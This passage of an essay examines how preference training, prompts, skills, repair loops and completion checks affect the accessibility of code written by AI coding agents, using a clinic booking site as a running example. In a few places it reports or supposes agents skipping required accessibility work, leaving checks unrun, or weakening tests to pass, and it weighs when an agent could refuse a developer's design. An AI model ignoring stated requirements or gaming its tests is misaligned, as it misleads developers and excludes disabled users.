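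For most commercial models, outsiders can't check even this much. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis showing that after 2022 the developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were. They add that the main public datasets either have one annotator per example or merge several people's answers into a single label. Once answers are merged, nobody can recover what a disabled minority preferred, even if the developers recruited one. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's answers separately, with background information that lets researchers correct for an unbalanced sample.

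Recruiting a wider range of people does not help if the responses they choose between are all alike. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 leading models gave such similar answers that existing datasets could not reveal some common differences in people's values. Among sets of four responses that models wrote independently, only 15% included one that favoured traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses together and make their values diverse, the share rose to 60%.

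The same difficulty would arise with websites. Suppose one in ten of an agent's booking pages works with a screen reader. If a blind rater compares random pairs of these pages, only 18% of the pairs will contain one page that works and one that doesn't (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). In 81% of pairs both pages fail, so the rater's choice can't identify an accessible page. A laboratory could ask the agent for versions of a page that differ in how they handle keyboard focus or name their controls, so that more of the rater's time produces useful information.

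### How the people who cannot book lose the vote

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that a rater prefers one output to another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two outputs have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is one half. A larger gap between the rewards makes the rater more likely to prefer the output with the higher reward. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

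Suppose the clinic has two possible booking pages. Page A is prettier, but its button is a clickable `div` that screen-reader users can't operate. Page B is plainer and works for everyone. Of 100 raters, 95 are sighted and use a mouse, and each prefers A with probability 0.7. The other five use screen readers and always prefer B. Then A wins

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0 = 66.5%

of comparisons. Without the five screen-reader users it would have won 70%. Including them reduces A's lead in reward from 0.85 to 0.69, which is not nearly enough to change which page training favours. More data wouldn't help either, because it would only measure the 66.5% more precisely.

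The pages would tie if screen-reader users made up about 29% of the raters, since 0.7 × (1 − 0.286) is 0.5. That is far more than their share of any general population. Even if page A were unusable for all of the 16% of people who, by WHO's estimate, have a significant disability, it would still win 58.8% of comparisons.

Common methods of quality control could remove the five altogether. Cai and Li's method for finding careless users assumes that a user picks model A's response with probability

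1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is the average preference for model A and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If model A tends to write pages like page A and μ is 0.665, even the most attentive user should choose it between half and two thirds of the time. Someone who never chooses it doesn't fit the formula at any value of η. The closest fit is zero, the value for a person who clicks at random, so the filter would discard the most consistent raters in the pool. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their requests differ, and grouping them by how they use the web could prevent this mistake.

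### Why pooling amounts to a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data. Whether the rater uses a screen reader is an example. They proved that if raters compare all pairs of outputs equally often, a reward model that does not account for hidden context ranks the outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

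When the Bradley-Terry model fits the data as well as possible, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins. An output's predicted wins increase with its reward, so ranking the outputs by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins.

We can see how this affects accessibility by adding a page C that looks as good as A and works as well as B. Sighted raters have no preference between A and C, and screen-reader users have none between B and C.

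| Page | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pretty, but unusable by screen reader | – | 66.5% | 47.5% | 57.0% |
| B: plain and usable | 33.5% | – | 31.0% | 32.3% |
| C: pretty and usable | 52.5% | 69.0% | – | 60.8% |

This is more encouraging than the comparison between A and B. When the other raters are indifferent, the five screen-reader users decide the result, so C comes first, and an agent that can write pages like C will learn to do so. Including a few disabled raters can be enough when the accessible version, such as a native button, is no worse for other users.

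But their influence is small. The fitted rewards put C only 0.10 above A, and 0.80 above B. Making a page pretty therefore adds nearly eight times as much reward as making it usable with a screen reader. If an agent can't do both, for example because the page needs a complicated calendar, training will push it towards A. C's small advantage over A is also hard to detect. A laboratory would need about 3,100 comparisons of those two pages, or of pages that differ in the same way, to have a four in five chance of distinguishing C's 52.5% from an even split.

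A Borda count also doesn't account for how much is at stake for each person. The sighted raters only slightly prefer A's appearance, while the screen-reader users can't make an appointment with it, yet each rater's preference counts equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range would be a sign to the laboratory that raters disagree for some hidden reason, though a disagreement that affects only 5% of ratings might be hard to tell from ordinary carelessness.

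### Other ways to combine the ratings

If a laboratory knows which raters use screen readers, it can train a separate reward r_g for each group g and combine them with weights of its choosing:

R(x, y) = Σ w_g r_g(x, y)

With a separate reward for each group, the laboratory no longer has to weight groups by their number of raters. In the contest between A and B, counting each screen-reader user's vote 7.6 times would produce a tie. The laboratory can also see when one group's score falls while the average rises.

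Training separate reward models for different groups of raters has practical drawbacks. Raters have to disclose a disability, or at least how they use a computer, and some won't want to. "Disabled people" is also too broad a group, since a label on a page that helps a blind visitor can obstruct someone who uses speech input. But dividing raters more finely leaves fewer ratings for each reward model. There is also a mathematical problem when every member of a group prefers page B to page A, because the Bradley-Terry model then fits best with an infinite gap between the two pages' rewards. Developers prevent this by limiting the size of rewards, and those limits then determine how much being unable to book counts relative to looking plain.

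A laboratory could instead try to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. Xu and colleagues mention MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Chakraborty and others published in 2024. Leaving out the usual penalty for straying from the original model, it looks for the model π that achieves

max over π of min over g of E[r_g(x, y)]

where E is the average over requests x and the responses y that π writes. The method infers the groups from patterns in the ratings, so raters needn't disclose anything, though a group of five in a hundred might be too small for it to find.

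The rules can favour quite different pages. Suppose an agent can write three versions of the clinic's site, and each group's reward runs from 0 to 1:

| Version | Mouse users (95%) | Screen-reader users (5%) | Average over people | Average over groups | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, but no booking by screen reader | 0.90 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Fairly attractive, and works for both groups | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
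| Text only | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Averaging over people selects the version that shuts out screen-reader users. Weighting the two groups equally selects the middle version. The max-min rule selects the text-only version because the lower of its two group scores is 0.62 rather than 0.60. That choice would give nineteen in twenty visitors a noticeably worse page to raise the minimum score by 0.02.

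Max-min protects small groups by sometimes leaving large ones worse off. That is defensible when the small group gains something important, but here screen-reader users could already book. The rule also requires comparing scores such as 0.60 for one group and 0.62 for another, and separate reward models have no common scale. And if one group can't do well with any version, perhaps because the task is to retouch a photograph, the other groups' scores no longer affect the choice.

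Xu and colleagues describe a measure called minority regret that deals with the last problem. A group's regret is how far its reward falls short of the best it could have had. The largest regret of any group is 0.70 for the attractive version, 0.10 for the middle one and 0.28 for the text-only one, so minimising the largest regret would select the middle version. The measure still requires the groups' rewards to be on comparable scales.

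Treating access as a condition avoids most of these comparisons. The laboratory maximises the ordinary preference reward r, but only among pages that each group can use:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to s_g(x, y) ≥ τ_g for every group g

Here s_g is the share of group g's attempts at the task that succeed, and τ_g is the minimum the laboratory accepts. If τ_g is 0.9 and no screen-reader user can book on page A, then A is rejected, even if many people like its colours. The condition has to hold for each page, because if it applied only to the average over all pages, an agent could make up for an unusable clinic site with several easy ones.

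This rule suits accessibility better than a vote does, because a patient needs to be able to make an appointment whatever other visitors prefer. Neither WCAG nor the laws that draw on it make access depend on those preferences. Checking a condition also takes fewer raters than measuring a preference. If all five screen-reader users get stuck at the same button, that is enough to show that the page has a problem, without 3,100 comparisons.

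Rejecting pages that fall below a minimum also has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the minimum, and a page that barely meets it gets the same reward as one that is a pleasure to use. Requirements for different groups may conflict, for example over contrast, in which case no single fixed design passes. Early in training, hardly any pages may pass, so the model has few successes to learn from. The laboratory could instead subtract a penalty for failed attempts and increase it as the agent improves. But while the penalty is small, a page's looks can still outweigh the fact that it is unusable.

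A sensible combination would use the condition to decide which pages are acceptable and ratings to choose among them. It would count disabled people's ratings separately so that they affect this choice as well as the pass mark. In the table above, any minimum up to 0.6 would rule out the first version and leave people to choose between the other two. Nobody has yet tested such a combination on a coding agent.

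### Comparing two pages by screen reader

A sighted rater can look from one page to another and choose in seconds, but someone using a screen reader has to go through one page, remember it, and then go through the other. If the task is to make a booking, the second attempt is also likely to be easier because the person has just done a similar one. Comparing descriptions of a video is difficult for the same reasons. *VideoA11y* (2025) had 40 blind or low-vision people watch videos once with each of two descriptions, and balanced the order so that neither description benefited from coming second.

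A laboratory could do the same with the clinic's pages. Each rater would book an appointment on both pages, with a different doctor and time on each, and half would start with page A. They would report whether they succeeded and where they got stuck before saying which page they preferred and why. They need to be able to answer "neither", because a forced choice between two unusable pages would look like a real preference in the data. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting ratings as well as comparisons, since a comparison can't show whether the preferred page was good or only less bad.

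The rating task should resemble real use. Kreiss and colleagues found that blind people's overall ratings of an image description depended about as much on its relevance to the article as on how well it helped them imagine the picture. For example, describing the gazebo in a photograph is useful in an article about gazebos but not when the same photograph illustrates an article about sculpture. Raters who hear only a fragment of a page, such as a single label, can't judge relevance.

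How long rating takes depends on the task. In Kreiss and colleagues' study, most blind participants needed between 1.5 and 2.5 hours for 19 descriptions, while most sighted participants needed 20 to 30 minutes, but the blind participants also answered five open questions about each description. Lundgard and Satyanarayan planned about four minutes per chart for both groups, with blind people ranking descriptions of 15 charts in about an hour and sighted people ranking descriptions of five in about 20 minutes. So blind people are not necessarily slow raters, though using two whole pages will take longer than ranking a few paragraphs.

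Pay differs more consistently between blind and sighted participants. Kreiss and colleagues paid blind participants $75 each and sighted participants $6.15. Lundgard and Satyanarayan paid blind people $50 an hour and sighted people $10 to $12, because they reasoned that proficient screen-reader users have expertise that is hard to find. If comparing two booking pages takes 15 minutes, each comparison costs $12.50 at $50 an hour. A set of comparisons one twentieth the size of Community Alignment would then cost about $146,000 and take about 2,900 hours. A large laboratory could afford that, but finding the participants may be harder.

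Kreiss and colleagues note that the large crowdsourcing platforms are inaccessible to blind workers, so researchers have to recruit them in other ways. Kreiss and colleagues recruited through email lists, Lundgard and Satyanarayan through friends and Twitter, and Kang and colleagues through schools for the blind. Kreiss told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that developers often need much more data than the small blind population can provide, which is a reason to save disabled people's time for questions that only they can answer. The rating form also has to work for the people using it. Lundgard and Satyanarayan tried theirs with a blind colleague first and changed the order of its elements as a result.

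A laboratory could recruit fewer people by asking the same raters to judge pages for months. But they would learn how the agent usually builds pages and might cope with barriers that would stop a new visitor, so some raters should always be new.

### Preferences that people form while rating

Ratings don't always reflect settled preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Wording and order can then change the answer. When they removed the least consistent annotators in an analysis of two datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

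Web pages are in some ways easier to rate than harm. Whether a patient managed to book an appointment is a fact, and someone who spent ten minutes stuck in a calendar has a real reason to dislike it. Raters are more likely to make up a preference on the spot when both pages work and they have to decide, say, which one has clearer headings. Having to remember the first page probably makes such answers even less stable.

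Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some items later, in a different order and with reworded questions. If a rater prefers page B in March but page A in April, when the pages are shown in reverse order, the laboratory should give that preference little weight. It can still use the rater's report that both bookings succeeded.

Raters who each give the same answer every time may still interpret the question differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Similarly, a mouse user may take "easy to use" to mean that the page looks uncluttered, while a screen-reader user may take it to mean that the form takes few key presses to reach. Asking both how hard it was to find the form would make their answers easier to compare.

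Removing inconsistent raters is also riskier in a small group. If a laboratory has five screen-reader users and drops two, it loses 40% of its evidence about them. A rater may change their answer for a good reason, such as an update to their screen reader between sessions. It would help to record the software version at each session and ask the rater what changed, so that the laboratory doesn't discard a correct report of a new barrier.

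## Instructions, skills and completion checks inside the coding agent

Only an AI lab can retrain a model, but developers and makers of coding tools can change what the agent reads before it starts and what it must do before it finishes. A developer who relies on prompts has to remember to ask for accessibility every time, while a test that blocks faulty work only has to be set up once.

### Asking in the prompt

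Asking a model for accessibility can make its code much more accessible. In *When LLM-Generated Code Perpetuates User Interface Accessibility Barriers*, Guriță and Vatavu (2025) compared code that models wrote from ordinary prompts with code from prompts that asked for accessibility. Expert reviewers found a violation rate of 58% for the ordinary prompts and 19% for the accessibility prompts. Keyboard access rose from 48% to 94%, and correct heading structure from 33% to 89%. An automated test gave the opposite ranking, with violation rates of 15.9% and 17.3% respectively, so someone who relied on it would have thought that asking didn't help.

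Developers rarely ask for accessible code. None of the 16 developers in the first study by Mowar and colleagues mentioned accessibility in a prompt, not even the two who knew WCAG. GitHub publishes a prompt that turns its Copilot assistant into an accessibility coach, but a developer has to know about it and paste it in.

### Instructions that apply by default

Mowar and colleagues adapted GitHub's prompt and built it into CodeA11y, an extension for Copilot. One part of CodeA11y writes code on the assumption that the developer knows nothing about accessibility. Another reads an automated checker's reports and suggests fixes. A third reminds the developer to finish what the model can't, such as replacing a placeholder with a real image description.

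Twenty novice developers used Copilot for some tasks and CodeA11y for others, without knowing that the study was about accessibility. The researchers scored each result as 0 (unacceptable), 1 (average) or 2 (good):

| Task | Copilot | CodeA11y |
|---|---|---|
| Label a form and make it work from the keyboard | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Give a button enough contrast | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Describe an image | 0.1 | 0.7 |
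| Write descriptive links | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The improvement in forms is fairly clear, but the improvements in contrast and images are less certain because they are significant only in a one-sided test. When the researchers asked afterwards about new coding practices, only four participants mentioned accessibility, so the default instruction seems to have worked without their attention. The reminders, which relied on participants noticing them, achieved less. Half of the participants still wrote uninformative image descriptions with CodeA11y, and some deleted accessibility code while adjusting how a page looked.

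Microsoft used the 32 requests described earlier to test default instructions on newer models working as agents. A page passed only if it satisfied selected axe-core rules and every hand-written test for its request. Fairchild's *AI-generated accessibility, an update* quotes the shortest instruction in full: "All output MUST be accessible."

| Guidance | Pages that passed | Input tokens per page |
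|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 70,000 |
| One sentence | 37% | 78,000 |
| A basic instruction file | 60% | 105,000 |
| A skill, first version of the page | 82% | 187,000 |
| The same skill, after a review step | 86% | 383,000 |

Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, determine most of the cost. Adding one sentence of instruction tripled the pass rate and increased input tokens by about 11%. The sentence contains no information about accessibility, so the models must already have been able to avoid many of the faults they produced without it.

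The skill has checklists for many kinds of component, and the agent reads only those for the component it is building. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed 8% of the time without guidance. With the skill, it did best of all the models. The review step added about four percentage points to the pass rate and used twice as many input tokens as the first version.

These pass rates may overstate how well the skill works if its checklists cover the same points as the tests. Suppose the clinic's form has a group of checkboxes for the days that suit a patient, with a line of help text. The code should link the help text to the checkboxes so that a screen reader announces it. Without guidance, the models failed to do this in at least 90% of their attempts at such groups. A checklist that mentions help text can correct this, but the improvement would be weak evidence about faults that neither the checklist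 nor the tests include.

### What two skills did to 24 websites

Huq and colleagues tested skills on whole websites. They found 3,658 different web accessibility skills on GitHub and examined the 50 most popular. Nearly all of these start only when the developer asks for them, so they still depend on the developer remembering to ask. They chose a general skill for auditing accessibility and a narrower one with three scripts for checking contrast, then rewrote the descriptions so that agents would load the skills unprompted after building a site.

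They chose 24 of the sites that agents had built without accessibility guidance, eight from each project. The same combinations of agent, model and reasoning effort then built each site again, once with each skill:

| Average result | No skill | General skill | Contrast skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
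| Functional tests passed | 97.44% | 78.43% | 94.27% |
| Runs that checked accessibility | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Tokens used | 2.84 million | 4.36 million | 4.01 million |

Both skills raised the accessibility score significantly, though every site still had violations. The general skill reduced faint text almost as much as the specialised one. It helped the meal planners and travel journals but not the course catalogues, where four sites improved and four got worse. Blind testers reported slightly fewer issues on the sites built with it.

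The general skill also reduced the share of functional tests passed, from 99% to 85% for the catalogues, from 93% to 62.5% for the planners and from 100% to 87.5% for the journals. A few sites may have stopped working entirely. The planner and journal averages would fit if three of the eight planners and one of the eight journals failed every test and the rest passed them all. Other combinations give the same averages, but if this is what happened, opening each site after the last edit would have caught the problem.

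Broken sites could also make the accessibility results look better than they were, because a form that never loads has no unlabelled fields. The planners, which lost the most function, also had the largest accessibility gain, 7.18 points. Broken sites can't explain the whole improvement, though, since the contrast skill raised the overall score slightly more and lost little function.

Huq and colleagues point to earlier studies in which extra requirements for style or security also made agents' code less correct. They don't trace the broken functions to particular edits. The difference between the skills may arise because fixing contrast mostly means changing colours, while a general audit encourages an agent to rewrite controls that already work.

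With the general skill, agents mentioned accessibility in every run with readable reasoning, but in 13 of the 24 runs they never checked it. The contrast skill included scripts, which accounted for 157 of the 166 accessibility checks agents made with that skill. Agents seem more likely to run a script they are given than to work out a test from written advice.

The extra reasoning and checking raised token use by 53% with the general skill and 41% with the contrast skill. Some of the general skill's extra tokens went into changes that created new faults, including the ARIA labels described earlier that left out a control's visible words. A native button with clear text usually needs no ARIA label, because its text is already its accessible name. Huq and colleagues recommend that skills favour native HTML, discourage unnecessary ARIA and require another audit after every repair.

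### Sending the checker's report back to the agent

Instead of relying on advice, a tool can run a checker on the page, give the model the report and ask for a better version. FeedA11y, published by Suh and colleagues in 2025, works this way, and the A11yn paper later compared it with A11yn's own training. A multi-agent system presented by Aljedaani and others in 2026 also audits a generated website and repairs it, repeating both steps until the result is satisfactory. According to Huq and colleagues, both methods made the code more accessible, but Suh and colleagues also saw more ARIA, and more ARIA errors, when they asked models for accessible code.

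Repeated repair attempts don't always help. Oyelayo and colleagues had the model Kimi K2.5 repair 308 pages, once with a single attempt and once with up to three. A repair passed if it had fewer violations than the original, valid HTML and much the same structure.

| | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per page, from 3.98 before repair | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| Pages with no violations left | 25.7% | 23.7% |
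| Total cost | $4.92 | $7.50 |

With up to three attempts allowed, 67% of the pages passed on the first and 2% on the second, while 31% failed all three. The model also introduced faults. On one page, it gave buttons the ARIA role of radio buttons without grouping them. A screen reader then announces each button as one of several choices, but the code doesn't show which choices belong together.

A more elaborate system, *A11YRepair* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), did benefit from further rounds. It repaired the source code of real projects on GitHub. On ten projects, violations fell by 75% after one round and by 87% after three, and new violations fell from 171 to 55.

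The feedback may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues gave the model the checker's list of remaining violations, which identifies what to fix. Oyelayo and colleagues describe their feedback as high-level and suspect that the model couldn't resolve the remaining faults from static HTML alone. A message that a page has failed is of little use if the model can't identify which element caused the failure or has no access to the stylesheet that sets the element's colour.

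A11YRepair also groups violations by component and cause instead of handling each one separately. Huang and colleagues illustrate the reason with three icons that had no text alternatives. An agent that fixed them one by one added titles to the first two icon drawings, then put an ARIA label for the third in the code that displays the icons. That label conflicted with the earlier titles, and the checker reported two new mismatches between visible text and accessible names. When the violations are grouped, the model can fix all three icons with one edit.

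Across the benchmark's 60 projects, A11YRepair reduced 8,886 violations by 77%, at a cost of about two cents each. It also introduced 679 new violations, about a third of those left at the end.

More guidance sometimes made the repairs less effective. Violations fell by 75% with no WCAG documentation, by 78% when the system added documentation only for complicated faults, and by 59% when it added documentation for every fault. Huang and colleagues think the irrelevant text made the model worse at simple repairs. Microsoft's skill may have done well because it loads only the guidance for the component in question.

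A manual review of the results for ten projects found six side effects that the checker had missed. Five came from contrast repairs that changed meaningful colours, such as the one that marks the menu item under the pointer. If the clinic's calendar shows the chosen day in a slightly darker shade, an agent that darkens every date may make all the numbers readable but leave patients unsure which day they picked.

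### A check that must pass before the task is done

With all of these methods, the agent can still decide that accessibility is good enough. In *LLM biased against accessible code (Claude Code issue #56079)*, Gustafson links to a bug report from a user who found that Claude Code treated accessibility fixes as optional, even though the project file explicitly required WCAG compliance. We can't tell from one report how often this happens, but it is consistent with the 13 runs in which the agent loaded an accessibility skill and never checked the site.

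Huq and colleagues conclude that accessibility has to be one of the conditions for finishing a task. Similarly, Fairchild recommends that teams automatically check every proposed change and block any that makes accessibility worse. An agent already has to make its code run before it can finish, and it could be required to make the code accessible too.

A checker alone would be a weak condition. *Where Accessibility Lives in the Agent Pipeline* describes a typical generated dialog, which has the right role and name and closes with Escape. It might pass a checker, but in most cases it still mishandles keyboard focus. The clinic's appointment dialog had this kind of fault when it closed. A short test written with Playwright, a tool that controls a browser, can catch it:

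```js
test('choose a time from the keyboard', async ({ page }) => {
  await page.goto('/book');
  const pick = page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Choose a time' });
  const done = page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Done' });

  await pick.focus();
  await page.keyboard.press('Enter');
  await expect(done).toBeFocused();
  await page.keyboard.press('Enter');
  await expect(pick).toBeFocused();
});
```

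The last line fails until the agent adds the missing `pick.focus()`. The test also fails if "Choose a time" is a clickable `div`, because the browser finds no button with that name. A passing test doesn't show that a blind person would understand the calendar.

With such a condition, the agent shouldn't be able to edit the tests, or it could pass by weakening them. The functional tests have to run again after the last accessibility fix, because the general skill's results suggest that fixes can break a working site. On an old website with hundreds of violations, it makes sense to apply the condition only to new ones at first, or the agent could never finish a small change.

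The agent also needs a limit on repair attempts. Nearly a third of the pages in the repair study by Oyelayo and colleagues still failed after three attempts, and some checker reports are false alarms. After a few attempts, the agent should leave the task unfinished and show the developer what still fails, rather than keep rewriting the page at the developer's expense.

It is still unclear how much a completion check adds to instructions and skills. *Can your AI pass the accessibility test?*, a talk at a Microsoft conference by Fisher, Gustafson and Lorenz (2026), listed deterministic tools (programs that give the same verdict every time) as a step beyond skills. But Microsoft's published comparison covers two sets of instructions and one skill, with no separate result for such tools. A direct test would be to have a coding agent build the same sites with a skill alone and with a skill plus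 a completion check, then have disabled people try to use them.

### What the companies' own norms ask of a model

Model developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, and these apply even when a project has no instructions about accessibility. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to work as a conscientious professional would, which includes doing careful work even if nobody will check it and not harming third parties on behalf of the people it works for. Visitors to a generated website are third parties in this sense, so the constitution gives the model a reason to consider them.

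The constitution also holds the model to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what someone tells it to do. Nobody at the clinic asked for a clickable `div`, so the agent is responsible for that choice. If the clinic's owner insists on pale grey text after hearing the objection, much of the responsibility moves to the owner.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell a model to point out briefly when a request may conflict with the user's longer-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. An agent could follow this by warning the clinic that it will lose patients who can't book. But the agent would be giving that warning for the clinic's sake, not the patients', so the rule does little to protect end users when excluding them doesn't harm the developer.

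General norms like these leave the model to judge which HTML element to use and when to run a checker, and a model that follows them may still write a `div` by default. An instruction file or a completion check is more likely to change the code. The norms matter more when the agent has identified a barrier that the developer doesn't want removed.

### When the developer declines an accessible design

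Huang and colleagues submitted A11YRepair's patches to open-source projects, one per project. Developers merged 61 of them, including some at projects run by Google and Microsoft, but one developer rejected a contrast fix because they preferred the weaker contrast. The researchers conclude that a person should stay involved in repairs, since meeting WCAG doesn't guarantee that a design fits a project's brand or style.

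That is reasonable for the developer's own interests, but end users have to read the faint text. Most accessible choices don't raise this conflict. Developers are unlikely to object to a native button that looks the same as a `div`, so an agent should use one without asking. It only needs to ask when accessibility changes something the developer cares about, such as appearance, cost or the time a task takes.

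The agent can often find a design that satisfies both sides. The clinic's bluish grey, `rgb(148, 163, 184)`, has a contrast ratio of 2.56 on white. A darker shade of a similar hue, `rgb(100, 116, 139)`, has a ratio of about 4.76 and passes. An agent that offers this colour, with a screenshot, is more likely to persuade the owner than one that cites a success criterion.

Another compromise is to keep the pale text and show darker text to visitors whose device settings request more contrast. This helps people who have changed the setting, but many who need darker text won't have done so. Mowar and colleagues cite a survey in which only 10% of older adults knew what "accessibility" meant, so the others hadn't turned on settings that could have helped them.

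If the owner still says no, the agent could refuse to continue, because patients have no say in the decision and may bear all of the harm. But the owner could then change the colour by hand or switch to another agent, and the patients would gain nothing. The agent may also be wrong about the barrier, since checkers raise false alarms and a contrast ratio of 4.48 is hardly worse than one of 4.54. An agent that refused over every failed criterion would soon lead developers to turn off its accessibility checks.

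The agent should object more firmly when visitors stand to lose more. For slightly faint text in a footer, a sentence of explanation is enough. If the owner wants a calendar that works only with a mouse, the agent should say plainly that some patients won't be able to book, and offer to add a simple list of times beside it that they can use. Refusing seems justified mainly when a design is meant to keep disabled people out, which is probably rare.

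Whatever the owner decides, the agent shouldn't describe the finished site as accessible. It should record the barrier and the owner's decision in the project's files, so that the next agent doesn't mistake the pale text for an oversight or assume that nobody needs it changed.

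## Complaints, law and disabled people's own coding as feedback after release

Once a website is public, visitors who can't use it can tell its owner. Suppose a blind patient writes to the clinic that their screen reader jumps to the top of the page after they choose an appointment time. The message may help only the clinic's patients or also people who use other websites, depending on what happens to it.

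### The path of one complaint

The receptionist who reads the message and the owner who pastes it into the coding agent may not know what keyboard focus is. The agent may find that the script never calls `pick.focus()` and add the line. This would fix the dialog, but the agent could later remove the line or make the same mistake on another clinic's website.

To prevent this, the developer can keep a keyboard test like the one in the previous section, which fails if the fault returns. They can also add a rule about dialogs and focus to the project's instructions. An AI lab could turn the broken page into a training task, with the complaint as the request and the test as the reward, but it would first have to hear about the complaint.

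A patient's complaint might affect the agent's training through the developer. If a company trains its agent on developers' reactions, as Cursor does, an annoyed message from the clinic's owner could count against the agent's work. But the complaint may take weeks to arrive, and by then training has probably already treated the faulty dialog as a success, because the developer kept it.

GitHub's *Continuous AI for accessibility* describes how the company handles accessibility complaints. About 90% of them arrive through a public discussion board, where other users can confirm a problem or add to the description. A staff member opens a tracking issue, and Copilot suggests which WCAG criteria the fault violates, how severe it is and whom it affects. Copilot also lists simple tests so that the staff member, who may work in sales or support, can reproduce the problem. Accessibility specialists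 then check the analysis and fix the fault or assign it to another team. Once the fix is out, GitHub asks the person who complained to try it, and closes the issue only when that person confirms that it works, which no checker can do.

The share of issues that GitHub closed within 90 days rose from 21% to 89%, and the average time to resolve an issue fell from 118 days to 45. Copilot may account for only part of the improvement, because GitHub had first gathered its scattered reports in one place and sorted through years of backlog. GitHub also sells Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It doesn't explain what happens when someone never replies to a request to test a fix, although it says that every issue in the latest quarter closed within 60 days.

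Between 75% and 80% of the complaints were about faults that GitHub's audits had already found. Complaints were therefore more useful for deciding what to fix first than for discovering new barriers, and GitHub raises a fault's priority when several users report it.

Little of this reaches a model's training. When specialists correct Copilot's analysis, they edit the instruction files it reads, which is easier than retraining a model. The same instructions guide Copilot when it helps GitHub's teams write accessible code, so what GitHub learns from a complaint can improve later code if someone adds it to those files. GitHub doesn't mention turning complaints into automated tests or training examples.

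Complaints often get a slower response elsewhere. For *The Dilemma of Building Do-It-Yourself (DIY) Solutions for Workplace Accessibility*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 blind and low-vision software professionals. Their requests for accessibility support at work typically went unanswered for months, and some were never answered. The professionals sometimes succeeded by acting together. When the programming tool Jupyter Notebook was inaccessible, members of a mailing list for blind programmers opened one public issue and kept commenting so that it stayed near the top. The developers eventually replied and made the tool more accessible. This worked because the users knew one another and knew how software projects handle issues, which is probably not true of the clinic's patients.

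### What the law adds

A complaint is harder to ignore when the law supports it. A US rule requires state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Governments with a population of 50,000 or more had until 24 April 2026, but the Department of Justice (2026) postponed the deadline to 26 April 2027 four days before it was due to take effect. Smaller governments and special districts now have until 26 April 2028. The Department may also revise the rule's requirements and has left open the possibility of another delay.

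Two of the Department's reasons for the delay involved AI. It had expected technology to make compliance easier, but found that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. Governments were also using generative AI to produce a lot of new content that might be inaccessible. The Department estimated that the delay would save governments $2.8 billion over ten years, but could not quantify what disabled people would lose.

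Governments still have a general duty under the Americans with Disabilities Act to make their online services accessible. If the clinic belongs to a large county, its patients can rely on a more specific standard once the new deadline arrives. A patient who can't book could sue, and a court could order the county to fix the page and pay the patient's legal fees.

The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive that has applied since 28 June 2025, covers many private businesses that serve consumers, including online shops and banks. National authorities enforce it, and consumers can also take action. It exempts service businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover. Many people who publish websites without being able to read the code probably run businesses that small, so the Act may not cover some of the sites where nobody checks the agent's work.

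Neither law excuses an owner just because an agent wrote the code. The US rule applies to content that a government provides "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so the county remains responsible whether its own staff, a web agency or an agent built the page. The law firm Reed Smith advises these governments' digital service contractors to keep working towards compliance too. The county might recover its costs from an agency that had promised an accessible site, depending on their contract.

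The law applies less directly to the company that made the coding agent. The US rule regulates governments, and the European Act's duties for websites fall on the businesses that offer the service. A company that advertises its agent's output as compliant could face legal action over that claim, as accessiBe did over its overlay. Otherwise, the law mostly affects AI companies through their customers. If enough customers fear lawsuits and choose agents that write accessible code, AI companies have a commercial reason to train for it. But a clinic owner who can't tell the two buttons apart would struggle to choose such an agent.

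Laws based on WCAG also make automated checkers more attractive. An owner who worries about lawsuits wants evidence of compliance, and a clean scan is the cheapest kind. Associations of schools warned the Department that tight deadlines could lead to hurried "box-checking". The Department complained that W3C can change its explanations of WCAG at any time, so governments can't be sure what the rule requires. A fixed list of automated tests would give them that certainty. Defining in advance what makes a page usable for blind patients is harder.

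A clean scan doesn't prove compliance. WCAG requires keyboard access, but checkers miss most keyboard failures, so a patient who can't reach the booking button with a keyboard has a case even if the checker reported nothing. The patient has a weaker case if the problem is a confusing menu that no criterion covers. WCAG 2.2 added a criterion that people must be able to do with simple clicks what others do by dragging, which someone with a tremor may need, but the US rule uses an older version without it.

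### When disabled people write the software themselves

Disabled people can have coding agents build tools for their own use instead of waiting for others to make software accessible. The developer and the end user are then the same person, so the agent gets feedback from the person who needs the tool to work.

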